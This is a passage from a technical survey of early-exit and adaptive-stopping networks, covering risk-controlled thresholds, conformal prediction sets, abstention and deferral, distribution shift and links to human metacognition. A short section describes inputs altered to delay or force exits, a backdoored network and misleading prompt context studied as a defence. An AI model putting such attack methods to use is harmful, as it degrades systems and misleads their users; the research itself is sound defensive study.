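At the smaller budget, changing the target accounts for 1.55 of the 2.47 points gained. At the larger one, it accounts for only 0.45 of 1.37 points, and most of the gain comes from estimating correctness better.

The second-highest class probability held much of the useful information. Given only the highest probability, the stopping predictor had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as temperature scaling. Adding the second-highest raised it to 0.78, and adding more did not raise it further. When the top two probabilities are close, a later exit may still be able to correct the answer, whereas probability spread thinly over many classes may mean that more computation won't help.

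This may also explain why a deliberately overconfident network had a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than a calibrated one, despite having a much higher ECE. Kubaty and colleagues calibrated a Multi-Scale DenseNet on CIFAR-100 by temperature scaling, then multiplied the temperatures by 0.3 to make an overconfident version and by 3 to make an underconfident one.

The thresholds were again set so that a fixed share of images left at each exit, so only the order of the images, ranked by confidence, mattered. As the temperature falls, this order increasingly depends on the gap between the two highest class scores, the same comparison that helped the stopping predictor. The result therefore shows that ECE is a poor guide to which network stops well, not that overconfidence is useful.

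### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a simple confidence threshold gives the best possible decisions about when to use a second model if that model's improvement over the first is always larger on inputs the first is less likely to get right. This is the case, for example, if the second model is equally likely to be right on every input.

The first model's confidence is a poor guide to when to use a second model that is good only at some inputs. In one experiment, the first model recognised all ImageNet classes, while the larger second model was trained on all the dog images but only 2% or 4% of the others. A confidence threshold sent uncertain images of other objects to the dog specialist, which was often worse at classifying them. Rules that accounted for the second model's chance of being right sent it mainly dog images and were more accurate. When the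 second model was trained on all the images, these rules offered little or no advantage.

Jitkrittum and colleagues found a different failure when they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 CIFAR-100 classes. Both models did equally badly on those classes, but a confidence threshold kept passing such images to the second model. Rules trained to predict the benefit of the second model stopped passing them on when the first model's confidence was extremely low.

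A rule trained to predict the benefit of more computation can overfit. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images. A stopping predictor is most useful when many inputs have nothing to gain from more computation and the network's outputs can be used to identify them.

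### How much there is to gain

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured the value of continuing in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They compared the chance that the model's current answer is right with the chance that its final answer will be right. The difference is the accuracy gained or lost by stopping now.

Deciding whether to stop requires knowing how likely the present answer is to be right, as well as the final one. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the present answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first chain and lower it in the second. Tracking the forecast of final correctness over time does not help either, because an accurate forecast already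 accounts for any expected improvement or damage, so on average it does not change as the reasoning continues.

In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters continued four times from each of 379 points at which it had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer. When a false correction containing a wrong answer was inserted at 90 of the points, the model's immediate answer was right in only 32.2% of cases, but its final answer was right in 93.6%. A rule that stopped the model just after the false correction would therefore have greatly reduced its accuracy.

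Here the main benefit of stopping early is the computation it saves. A rule that used the right answers to stop each chain at its best point would have raised the model's accuracy by only 1.8 points while saving 39% of the tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain would have been 2.5 points. None of the 44 practical settings that the researchers tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using less computation.

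Average accuracy can make continuing look harmful when it is not. Among the smaller model's unfinished chains, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because easier problems finished early, leaving the harder ones. Likewise, low accuracy at the last exit of an early-exit network may only mean that the easy images exited earlier.

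Running a looped language model for more iterations can improve it only slightly. Wu and colleagues trained two models with 140 million parameters each, one to run three iterations and the other to run eight. The three-iteration model was about 0.02 bits per byte worse at predicting text, while their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24. Stopping early is unlikely to beat running all eight iterations, so a halting signal that averages three can improve on the three-iteration model by at most about 0.02. A developer can compare models with fixed iteration counts in this way before training any halting signal.

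### A high stop score with a wrong answer

One drawback of replacing confidence with a stop score is that a high value no longer means the answer can be trusted. In the example with four inputs, an ideal predictor would give the easy input and the hopeless input the same score at every exit.

Stopping early can be sensible even when a network's answer is wrong, as a test on unfamiliar images shows. Kubaty and colleagues trained a network on photographs and tested it on rough drawings of the same kinds of object. Only about 2% of its answers were right, and the average gap between its stop score and its accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.34 for calibrated confidence. More computation would rarely have corrected the answers, so stopping early was usually sensible, but a user who read the stop score as confidence would have trusted answers that were almost always wrong.

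Stopping time is ambiguous in the same way, for people as well as networks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) notes that people who fail quickly at a problem may have judged that further work had little value.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two reasons for stopping with two thresholds on a reasoning model's confidence. Above the upper threshold, the model stops because its answer is probably right. Below the lower one, it stops because it is unlikely to find the answer within its token limit. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so confidence has to keep growing for the model to continue.

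The test sets mixed questions that the model could solve within its limit with questions that it could not. When solvable questions outnumbered the others three to one, the upper threshold accounted for most of the reduction in tokens. When at least half were unsolvable, many questions never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Most solvable questions stopped at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones at the lower. A system that records which threshold ended the computation can therefore return the answer if it was the upper one and withhold it if it was the lower.

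## Stopping with guarantees, abstaining, and unfamiliar inputs

Wang and colleagues set their two thresholds for reasoning models using risk control. This family of statistical methods uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss under a limit the user sets. For an early-exit network, the loss is usually the harm done by stopping early. Risk control works even if the network is overconfident, because the method then picks a higher threshold. The Sudoku experiments that kept the first of several runs to halt instead used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, with no stated limit on errors.

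### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an early-exit network answers questions, and the loss is 1 when its early answer differs from the full network's answer and 0 when they match. The risk of a threshold is its average loss over all the questions the network might receive. A calibration set, a sample of such questions held out from training, provides an estimate. Here are invented results for 2,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%:

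| Threshold | Changed answers | Measured risk | Adjusted risk | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.015 | 0.0155 | 0.007 |
| 0.85 | 44 | 0.022 | 0.0225 | 0.043 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 0.035 | 0.0355 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.0505 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 0.070 | 0.0705 | 1 |

Lower thresholds save more computation, so the user wants the lowest one that keeps the risk within the limit. Based on the measured risk, that threshold is 0.75. But chance variation in the sample may have made the measured risk slightly too low, in which case the true risk at 0.75 is above 5%.

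The adjusted risk allows for some bad luck. With *n* questions, a measured risk of *R̂* and a largest possible loss of *B*, the condition is:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \text{limit}$$

Here *B* is 1, so the adjustment is the same as adding one more question with a changed answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the adjusted risk is 101/2,001, just over 5%, so the chosen threshold becomes 0.80. The risk is then at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, but an unlucky set can still lead to a threshold with a higher risk.

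The *p*-value supports a stronger guarantee. It is an upper bound on the chance of measuring a risk this low if the true risk were above the limit:

$$p = \exp\bigl(-2n\,\max(0,\ \text{limit} - \hat{R})^2\bigr)$$

A user who wants 95% certainty starts at the highest threshold, works downwards while the *p*-value is at most 0.05, and keeps the last threshold that passes, which is 0.85. The fixed order matters because testing all six thresholds and keeping the lowest that passes would give several chances for an overly risky threshold to pass by luck. If the search stops at the first failure, it can choose an overly risky threshold only when the first one it reaches passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

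This formula needs a lot of data. If 100 questions produced no changed answers, the *p*-value would still be 0.61, even though a true risk of 5% would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. Practical systems use tighter formulas.

### CALM

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of test to text generation. The method, CALM, lets each token leave an eight-layer language model at a different layer. When a token leaves early, the remaining layers lack a state for it that later tokens may need, so CALM copies the exit layer's state to those layers. To test the copying alone, Schuster and colleagues stopped each token at the first layer whose answer matched the full model's. Tokens used an average of only 1.53 layers, and the quality score for news summaries fell slightly, from 38.32 to 38.24.

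An early mistake can also change all the text that follows it, so CALM's threshold can start high and fall as the text gets longer. The calibration compares complete outputs because a changed word does not always change the meaning. For example, "wonderful and long" and "long and wonderful" differ from the first word but mean the same thing.

CALM offers two guarantees. Textual consistency limits how much the early-exit text differs from the full model's text, and needs no reference answers. Risk consistency limits how much worse the early-exit text is than the full model's when both are compared with reference answers. Both hold with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set. For news summaries, the results were:

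| Guarantee and limit | Signal | Average layers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual consistency, 0.25 | Margin | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| | Similarity of successive states | 7.97 | 1.01 |
| | Trained exit classifier | 4.51 | 2.04 |
| Risk consistency, 0.05 | Margin | 1.73 | 3.53 |
| | Similarity of successive states | 5.22 | 1.64 |
| | Trained exit classifier | 2.30 | 2.09 |

Risk control can limit the loss with any of these signals, but a poor signal needs such a high threshold that the model rarely stops early. The similarity of successive states, which is the signal here most like settling, saved almost no computation when the guarantee was for textual consistency.

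### Fewer calibration examples

CALM's experiments used thousands of calibration examples. In *Fast yet Safe* (2024), Jazbec, Timans and colleagues showed that 100 can be enough. On ImageNet, they limited the loss of accuracy relative to the full network to 5 percentage points. Averaged over four networks, early exiting reduced the number of layers used by 61% under a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, and by 46% under one that holds with 90% probability. The difference was smaller with 1,000 calibration images.

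These methods assume that average performance improves with depth, a condition called marginal monotonicity. The original proof of the average guarantee required the loss to improve with depth for every input, which is not true of real networks. The new proof requires this only on average.

Jazbec and colleagues also count the cases where an early exit corrects the full network's mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, stopping early at some threshold loses ten right answers and gains seven. The net loss is 3%, which is within a 5% limit. CALM counts only the ten losses, so it would reject that threshold.

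Preserving the network's confidence is harder than preserving its answers. In a test where the network labelled every pixel of a street scene, limiting the loss of labelling quality to 0.05 saved 34 to 36% of the depth, depending on how the network measured confidence. Limiting the error in the class probabilities to 0.05 saved 14 to 19%, and tightening that limit to 0.01 saved nothing. The comparison is only approximate because the two losses have different scales.

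### Agreeing with the full network and being right

Under a guarantee of agreement, a system can repeat every one of the full network's errors and still have a measured risk of zero. If the full network is right on 80% of inputs and early exits change at most 5% of its answers, the system is right on at least 75%. A limit on the loss of accuracy has the same weakness because it is also relative to the full network.

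*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) instead aims to limit the error rate among the images that leave at each exit. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 5%, the observed error was 4.8%, and images used 59% of the network's depth on average. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 gave an error of 6.8% at 72% of the depth, and an entropy rule gave 7.5% at 65%. SAFE-KD also trains its exits to imitate a stronger teacher network, so its exit threshold may not account for the whole difference.

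The theory behind that 5% is less secure than the result suggests. Khazem describes the guarantee in one place as a limit on errors among released images and in another as a limit on how often the confidence in the true class falls below a threshold. The method also calibrates each exit on all the calibration images, but in use a later exit receives only the images that earlier exits passed on. Suppose the second exit would accept 100 of the calibration images and misclassify five. If 60 of these, including one of the five errors, have already left at the first exit, the second exit releases the remaining 40 with four errors, an error rate of 10%.

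Even a sound guarantee of this kind limits only the average loss over inputs. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and early stopping loses 1% of the right answers on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. The average loss is 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit, but someone who asks only hard questions loses 30%.

### Prediction sets that stay consistent across exits

A network can indicate its uncertainty by returning a set of classes instead of one. Conformal prediction builds the set so that it contains the right class for a stated share of inputs, called the coverage, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the score of a class is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to it, so improbable classes have high scores. The procedure scores the right class for each of *n* calibration examples and takes the *k*th smallest score as a cut-off. For 90% coverage,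 *k* is 0.9(*n* + 1) rounded up. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If each exit builds its own prediction set, a class ruled out at one exit may reappear at a later one, as Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023) found in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*. They replaced the standard sets with confidence sequences, which are designed to be valid at every step at once and whose sets can only shrink.

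*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) addresses a related problem. Choosing an exit by looking at its set can destroy the coverage. For example, three exits might each return a single wrong class on a different 10% of inputs and a set of two classes, including the correct one, on the rest. Each exit then has 90% coverage, but a rule that stops at the first single-class set selects all the wrong sets, so its coverage is 70%.

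Their solution gives each class its highest score so far, which corresponds to its lowest probability so far. In the earlier example of the odd-angled horse, suppose calibration gives a cut-off equivalent to a probability of 0.15. At the first two exits, dog, horse and deer all stay above 0.15, so the set contains all three. At the third exit, dog falls to 0.12 and deer to 0.10, which leaves only horse. Dog and deer cannot return, even if their probabilities rise at the fourth exit.

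The calibration uses the scores at the last exit, which combine contributions from all the exits. The set of classes at each earlier exit contains the set at the last exit, so stopping sooner cannot reduce coverage. The user can change the stopping rule later without calibrating again, for example to accept sets of up to four classes when the system is busy.

Averaged over eight combinations of language task and model, with a coverage target of 0.90, the results were:

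| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Time relative to full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration at each exit | 0.814 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Separate calibration with a stricter target | 0.954 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Confidence sequences | 0.911 | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| General correction for choosing among sets | 0.903 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Highest score so far | 0.901 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Separate calibration was fastest because it stopped on sets that too often left out the right class. The general correction did as well as Habib and Shihab's method here. Their method did better on CIFAR-100 with 24 exits and only 100 calibration images, where its sets contained 0.8 fewer classes on average.

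Small calibration sets also make coverage less predictable. With 100 examples, coverage averaged about 0.90 over many draws of the calibration set, but the worst draw gave 0.841. With 1,500 examples, the worst draw gave 0.888. The method is of little use for choosing the next token in a language model, because the prediction sets averaged between 7,162 and 9,620 tokens and nearly every input ran to full depth.

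Coverage is still an average across inputs. If one input in five is hard, a system could reach 90% by covering every easy input and only half of the hard ones. Habib and Shihab note that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of input without further assumptions. Calibrating separately for known groups helps if each group has enough examples.

### Abstaining and deferring

When no exit gives a trustworthy answer, a system can abstain (give no answer) or defer (pass the input to a larger model or a person). Researchers measure its performance by the share of inputs it answers and the error rate among those answers. They call the share answered "coverage", but they also use that word for a separate quantity, how often a prediction set contains the right class.

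Abstaining on low confidence misses confident errors. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, train a second classifier at each exit to catch them. Their method, SPEED, works as follows:

1. It trains the exits in the usual way.
2. For each training example, it averages the probability of the correct class over all exits. It labels the third of examples with the lowest averages "hard" and the rest "easy".
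3. It freezes the network and trains a deferral classifier at each exit to predict this label from the internal state.
4. In use, an input leaves for the expert if the deferral classifier's score is too high. Otherwise, the network answers if exit confidence is high enough and continues to the next exit if it is not. At the last exit, only confidence decides.

One example is the film review "a movie with two stars", which is labelled positive, presumably because the stars are actors. The exits gave the wrong class an average confidence of 0.83, but the deferral classifier gave the review a score of 0.85, above the thresholds in use.

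Bajpai and Hanawal tested SPEED on the 12-layer version of BERT. One set of eight tests used the same kind of text as in training, and ten more moved to a new domain, for example from film reviews to reviews of hotels and restaurants. Some of their printed averages do not match the results for individual tasks, and the table gives corrected values for those:

| Method | Errors, familiar text (%) | Share answered (%) | Errors, new domains (%) | Share answered (%) |
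|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, always answers | 10.6 | 100 | 23.9 | 100 |
| Full network, abstains on low confidence | 5.9 | 83.9 | 15.8 | 77.7 |
| Patience rule, abstains on low confidence | 6.4 | 85.4 | 16.3 | 78.4 |
| SPEED | 4.9 | 86.0 | 13.2 | 79.1 |

SPEED more than halved the error rate on familiar text, but a simple confidence threshold at the last layer achieved most of that reduction. The deferral classifiers lowered the error rate by about one more percentage point while letting the network answer slightly more inputs. They also let the network defer early, and SPEED ran 2.05 times as fast as the full network. That speedup excludes the time the expert needs for the 14% of inputs deferred to it.

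For SPEED, Bajpai and Hanawal derive how accurate a deferral classifier has to be to meet a target error rate, rather than controlling risk on held-out data. If an exit is wrong on 20% of inputs and the target error is 10%, the deferral classifier can be wrong up to about 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would let through 60 of the 200 wrong answers and 560 of the 800 right ones, for an error rate of 9.7%. It would also defer the other 380 inputs. The calculation holds only if the classifier's error rate in use matches the assumed rate.

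Written reasoning raises the same problem, because a model may reason at length about a question that has no answer. *LYNX* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold on a small readout of the model's confidence. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases that express missing information, such as "without the details". Every 250 tokens, their rule divides the count by the length of the text so far and stops the model if the result crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, they record the highest value reached on each answerable calibration question and choose a level that only a set share of these questions, such as 5%, would ever cross. They calibrated on school mathematics and tested twelve models on four other sets of questions. The phrase count wrongly stopped between 2.6 and 5.5% of answerable questions and correctly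 stopped between 49 and 75% of unanswerable ones. With the same calibration method, a confidence score wrongly stopped up to 20.2% of answerable questions, and an entropy score up to 19.4%. A limit on length wrongly stopped 0.6% of answerable questions on one set and 20.7% on another, because some questions take longer to answer.

### When calibration data no longer represent the inputs

All these guarantees assume that calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Drawing both at random from the same source satisfies this. If the source changes, the threshold stays the same but the limit no longer applies. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the average loss was 3.9% when 10% of questions were hard. If half are hard, it rises to 15.5%, even though the network behaves as before on each kind of question.

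**Corrupted images.** In Bajpai and Hanawal's *Beyond Greedy Exits*, a model trained on clean photographs wrote captions for photographs with added random noise. The full network's caption score fell from 142.5 with light noise to 128.6 with heavy noise. The table shows how far each early-exit method fell below the full network at the same noise level:

| Stopping rule | Gap, light noise | Gap, heavy noise | Speed-up, light noise | Speed-up, heavy noise |
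|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 13.6 | 34.7 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| CALM | 11.0 | 18.3 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Risk-controlled threshold | 8.2 | 11.7 | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| Adaptive threshold (UAT) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.70 | 1.81 |

With heavier noise, all four rules stopped sooner, even though the captions got worse. The networks would have run longer if their confidence had fallen along with caption quality. The rules may have stopped sooner because a model that detects little in an image writes a generic caption, whose words are easy to predict. The risk-controlled threshold from *Fast yet Safe* still limited the loss of caption quality better than the learned gate, but its gap to the full network grew by about 40%.

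Bajpai and Hanawal's method, UAT, adjusts the threshold while the system is in use, choosing among ten values between 0.5 and 1. After each input, the chosen threshold receives a reward equal to the exit confidence multiplied by a reliability score, minus a penalty for each layer. UAT favours thresholds with a high average reward but occasionally tries the others. The adjustment needs no labels because a small extra output learns the reliability score during training.

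The lack of labels is also UAT's weak point. Its limit on risk assumes that the reliability score approximates the chance of being right. If both confidence and reliability are too high on unfamiliar inputs, the rewards favour the wrong thresholds and the system has no way to detect this. With this kind of noise, however, the scores evidently remained informative enough to help.

Results on classification are less complete. Khazem tested SAFE-KD on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its error was 30.2% at the first exit and 20.9% at the last, compared with 35.4% and 22.1% for an ordinary early-exit network. Khazem argues that the network is less confident on corrupted images and so sends them to later exits, but does not report the error rate among the images that exited early, a rate the method is meant to limit.

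**Unfamiliar classes.** When an image belongs to a class the network has never learned, every answer is wrong and no prediction set can contain the right one. If 10% of inputs are like this and coverage is 90% on the rest, overall coverage is 81%. A guarantee that the early exit's answer matches the full network's could still hold, because both can give the same wrong answer.

Captioning gives a milder test, because a model can describe an object without having a class for it. *Beyond Greedy Exits* includes a benchmark of photographs with objects missing from the captioning training data. Stopping early lowered scores more on these unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones. The gap to the full network grew from 2.7 to 5.0 points for CALM, from 2.3 to 4.6 for the risk-controlled threshold and from 1.2 to 2.1 for UAT. It grew even though the full network scored slightly higher on the unfamiliar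 objects, probably because its earlier training on other images had covered many of them.

**New domains.** SPEED's results show that a model can make many more errors on a new domain while abstaining hardly more often. A version trained on IMDB, a large set of film reviews, answered 87.6% of new IMDB reviews and got 3.9% of those wrong. A version trained on SST-2, another set of film reviews, answered 87.2% of the IMDB reviews and got 12.8% of those wrong. Averaged over all the domain changes, SPEED abstained on 21% of inputs, compared with 14% on familiar text. This was far from enough to keep the error rate steady, and the lowest error rate in the ten tests was 9.0%.

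SPEED still outperformed the confidence rules by 2.6 to 3.1 points in new domains, so its deferral classifiers had learned something that transfers. Path independence may also remain a useful signal under such changes, since it correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar mazes, but it applies only to looped networks.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can alter an input to delay its exit or to force one, and the two attacks break different parts of the guarantee. To delay the exit, the attacker keeps the leading classes nearly tied, so that confidence stays below the threshold at every exit. The input then runs through the full network, so the limit on loss from stopping early still holds, but the savings for that input disappear. If a network normally uses 4 of its 12 layers and 10% of inputs are altered this way, average use rises from 4 to 4.8 layers, and a batch that waits for its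 slowest input may take three times as long.

An attacker forces an early exit by making an early classifier confident in a wrong class. The calibration set did not contain these errors, so the limit on loss can fail. The patience rule should make this attack harder, as it did in the earlier test of altered text, although that attack targeted the answer rather than the exit time. Stopping early can also be safer, as it was for the network with a backdoor in its last layers.

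Misleading text in a prompt is a related case. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain mislabeled worked examples or passages that people had selected to mislead the model. Later layers tend to pick up these errors, so stopping early can avoid them. The system stops at the first sufficiently confident layer in the second half of the network, because layers in the first half were often confident in a wrong answer. If no layer in the second half is confident enough, the system ignores the added material and answers from the question alone.

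The loss compares the result with the answer the full model would give without the added material. The average loss stayed within the limit for every model and task tested. On a set of reading questions, the system ignored the passage for 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the others. In the misleading cases, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time.

This calibration assumes that future prompts will contain a similar mix of helpful and harmful material. Wynn and colleagues caution that it gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts. An attacker who can try many prompts can search for ones on which the system fails, and the average loss on the calibration set does not limit how badly it fails on them.

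## When an internal signal counts as self-monitoring

A network that stops, abstains or defers because of an internal signal resembles a person who answers or says "I don't know" depending on how sure they feel. People judge how sure they are partly by how they arrived at an answer. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026), a study of how people learn categories, notes that researchers have linked faster responses to higher confidence for over a century. It cites Kiani and colleagues (2014), who found that certainty depends on both the state of the evidence and the time taken to decide.

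Ease is a useful cue because it often accompanies correct recall or perception. It misleads when an answer comes easily for another reason. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, people may think of Sydney because it is the country's best-known city. People who reason in a hurry can also overlook part of a problem, and their answer then seems right because nothing slowed them down.

An answer can also come easily because it is common. When people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, the one they pick quickly and confidently tends to be the one most other people pick, whether or not it is right. Exits that share layers have a similar weakness, since they can all give the same wrong answer.

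Even in people, response speed and confidence are not interchangeable. Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2025), in *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence*, combined brain scans with electrical recordings during a visual task. They found that one pattern of connections between frontal and parietal areas distinguished fast from slow responses, and a different pattern distinguished high from low confidence.

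### Monitoring and control

Psychologists divide metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing how a mental task is going, and control is deciding what to do about it. A student who realises that they haven't understood a page is monitoring, and a student who rereads the page in response is exercising control. Either can occur without the other. The student may notice the problem and read on anyway, or may reread every page out of habit.

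In an early-exit network, computing a confidence score is the closest thing to monitoring, and stopping when the score passes a threshold is control. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, finds that AI research has made the most progress on detecting errors and has done very little on allocating mental resources. Adaptive stopping does allocate a resource, but only by adjusting how much more of the same computation to run, whereas a person who is stuck can also try another method or ask for help.

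A felt cue also differs from an explicit judgment. The feeling that an answer is right arrives quickly and without reasons, while an explicit judgment draws on beliefs, such as "I often mix up capitals and large cities", and can override the feeling. A halting signal is more like the felt cue because it is a single number, given without reasons.

A crude cue can still be useful if it triggers a more careful process. Shakarian describes a system that turns text into equations and passes suspected errors to a stronger language model. Only 48.8% of the suspected errors were real, but the system's overall accuracy was 87.7%.

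### Comparing networks with human reaction times

If ease is a cue for people, a network whose processing time rises and falls with theirs might seem to have the same cue. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, made such a comparison. They trained recurrent image networks whose outputs represent the amount of evidence for each class. Uncertainty, ε, is high when there is little evidence overall. Their reaction-time measure is the area under the uncertainty curve over a run of *T* steps:

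$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the uncertainty for one image is 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 over four steps, and for another it is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The final values are similar, but the measure adds the values from all four steps. The totals are 1.5 and 2.5, so the second image counts as slower.

The training used only the correct class labels, with no human reaction times. The results on four tasks were:

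| Task | Network accuracy (%) | Relationship with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98 | Correlation of 0.31 when they are |
| Which basket will a falling ball land in? | 84 | Correlation of 0.31 |
| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99 | Both rise with the length of the path |
| Is a scene natural or man-made? | 73 | Correlation of 0.19 |

These correlations are modest, accounting for about 10% of the variation in human times for the first two tasks and 4% for the scenes. People slow down when a maze path has more T-junctions, but the network did not, perhaps because it can explore many branches at once. The network also did not reproduce a pattern in human times for the most ambiguous scenes.

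The network's internal activity suggests why its timing resembles people's. In the dot task, activity started at each dot and gradually filled the object, so dots that were further apart took longer to connect. People are thought to spread their attention along an object in much the same way. The similar timing follows from this shared method, and neither the network nor people need to assess their own accuracy to produce it.

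In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) had their recurrent network stop when the entropy of its prediction, averaged over the steps so far, fell below a threshold. Twenty people and several networks sorted 96 photographs into living and non-living things. The recurrent network trained on everyday object categories predicted people's reaction times better than every feedforward network did, including one with the same sequence of computations but separate weights for each step. However, it predicted them less well than other people's reaction times did. Spoerer and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched human reaction times, although they tested it on different images and people.

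Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, built a network around a theory of how people decide. RTNet processes an image repeatedly, drawing slightly different weights each time, and adds up the evidence for each answer until one total reaches a threshold. Sixty people and 60 copies of each of four networks identified noisy handwritten digits. The table shows how well each network predicted people's results image by image, as a percentage of how well the rest of the group predicted them:

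| Network | Accuracy | Reaction time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5 | 79.6 | 64.8 |
| Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network | 0 | 64.4 | 54.1 |
| Early-exit network (MSDNet) | 16.1 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Cascaded network | 16.1 | 20.3 | 40.5 |

RTNet did best on all three measures. Rafiei and colleagues call its success "hardly surprising" because it accumulates evidence much like earlier psychological models that fit human decisions well.

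The early-exit network was faster when it was wrong, whereas people and the other three networks were faster when they were right. Most of its errors came from the early layers, which were less accurate. Rafiei and colleagues suggest that much stricter thresholds at the early exits might reverse the pattern, but they did not test this. Quick answers were more likely to be right in Dillon's Sudoku experiments, so whether a short halting time suggests a correct answer depends on the network.

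Later studies have found further similarities between network and human timing. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) fitted the number of steps a recurrent network takes to human reaction times, so a close match is to be expected. They also optimised a version for speed and accuracy without any human data, and it too accounted well for human reaction times.

Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, added a penalty for time to the training loss of a recurrent network with up to five steps. The network's output is a weighted average of its answers at each step, and the weights depend on the image. They used the average step under these weights as the network's time. This measure correlated with human reaction times, and part of the correlation remained after they controlled for image difficulty. Both people and the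 network were fastest on cars and slowest on deer.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) measured a feedforward vision model's time by the layer at which it reached its solution. This measure's correlation with human reaction time was 0.80, but only 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first appears to use averages over 19 groups of trials, which smooths out individual variation, and the second appears to use individual trials. The smaller figure suggests that depth is slightly related to human timing beyond what confidence explains.

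### Why similar timing does not show self-knowledge

A hard input can slow down two systems for different reasons. *Distributional signatures of computation* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, 2026) compared how long people and three models took to complete a visual search. The task was to find a 7 × 7 pixel face in a field of black and white pixels with 400 to nearly 320,000 locations. One model inspected random locations and another always inspected the location most likely to contain the face. The third, a simple network of spiking units, placed a window at random and rechecked any promising location.

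Average search time rose roughly in proportion to the size of the field for all three models and for the person who supplied the human data. Only the full distributions of search times distinguished the models. That person's searches were often short, with a long tail of slow ones, and the spiking network's distribution was the closest match.

The spiking network stops searching when the location it has found matches the true location of the face. The program supplies the true location, which a person in the experiment does not have. The network therefore does not need to estimate whether it is right, even though its timing is the most human-like of the models.

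Two other results show that timing reveals little about what a system has learned. In Spoerer and colleagues' comparison, none of the trained feedforward networks predicted human reaction times significantly better than a recurrent network with random, untrained internal weights. In the digit experiment, the recurrent network predicted people's reaction times fairly well but did not help predict which images they would get wrong.

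### Conditions for self-monitoring

An internal signal can reasonably be counted as self-monitoring if it arises from the system's own processing, it provides information about errors that the final answer's confidence does not, and the system itself uses it. The signal's timing alone is not enough to establish self-monitoring.

The requirement of added information can be written as a comparison of probabilities. With *c* for the final confidence and *s* for the signal, it is:

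$$P(\text{right} \mid c, s) \neq P(\text{right} \mid c)$$

Suppose a network gives 200 answers with a confidence of 0.8, and 160 of them are right. If 90 of the 100 answers with shorter halting times are right and only 70 of the other 100 are, halting time adds information beyond the confidence score. If each group has 80 right answers, halting time adds none, even if it predicts errors well across answers with different confidence scores.

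Four arrangements from the networks covered so far meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Arises from the processing | Adds information about errors | The system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed confidence threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe that only an experimenter reads | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Trained halting output | Yes | Depends on its training | Yes, if it controls stopping |
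| Signal fed back into the network | Yes | Depends on the signal | Only if it changes later processing |

When a network stops at a fixed confidence threshold, the score that stops it is also the confidence of the answer it returns, so the score adds no information beyond that confidence. The exit number might add some, as in the digit experiment, where early answers were more often wrong. But an ordinary early-exit network doesn't use that number after it stops.

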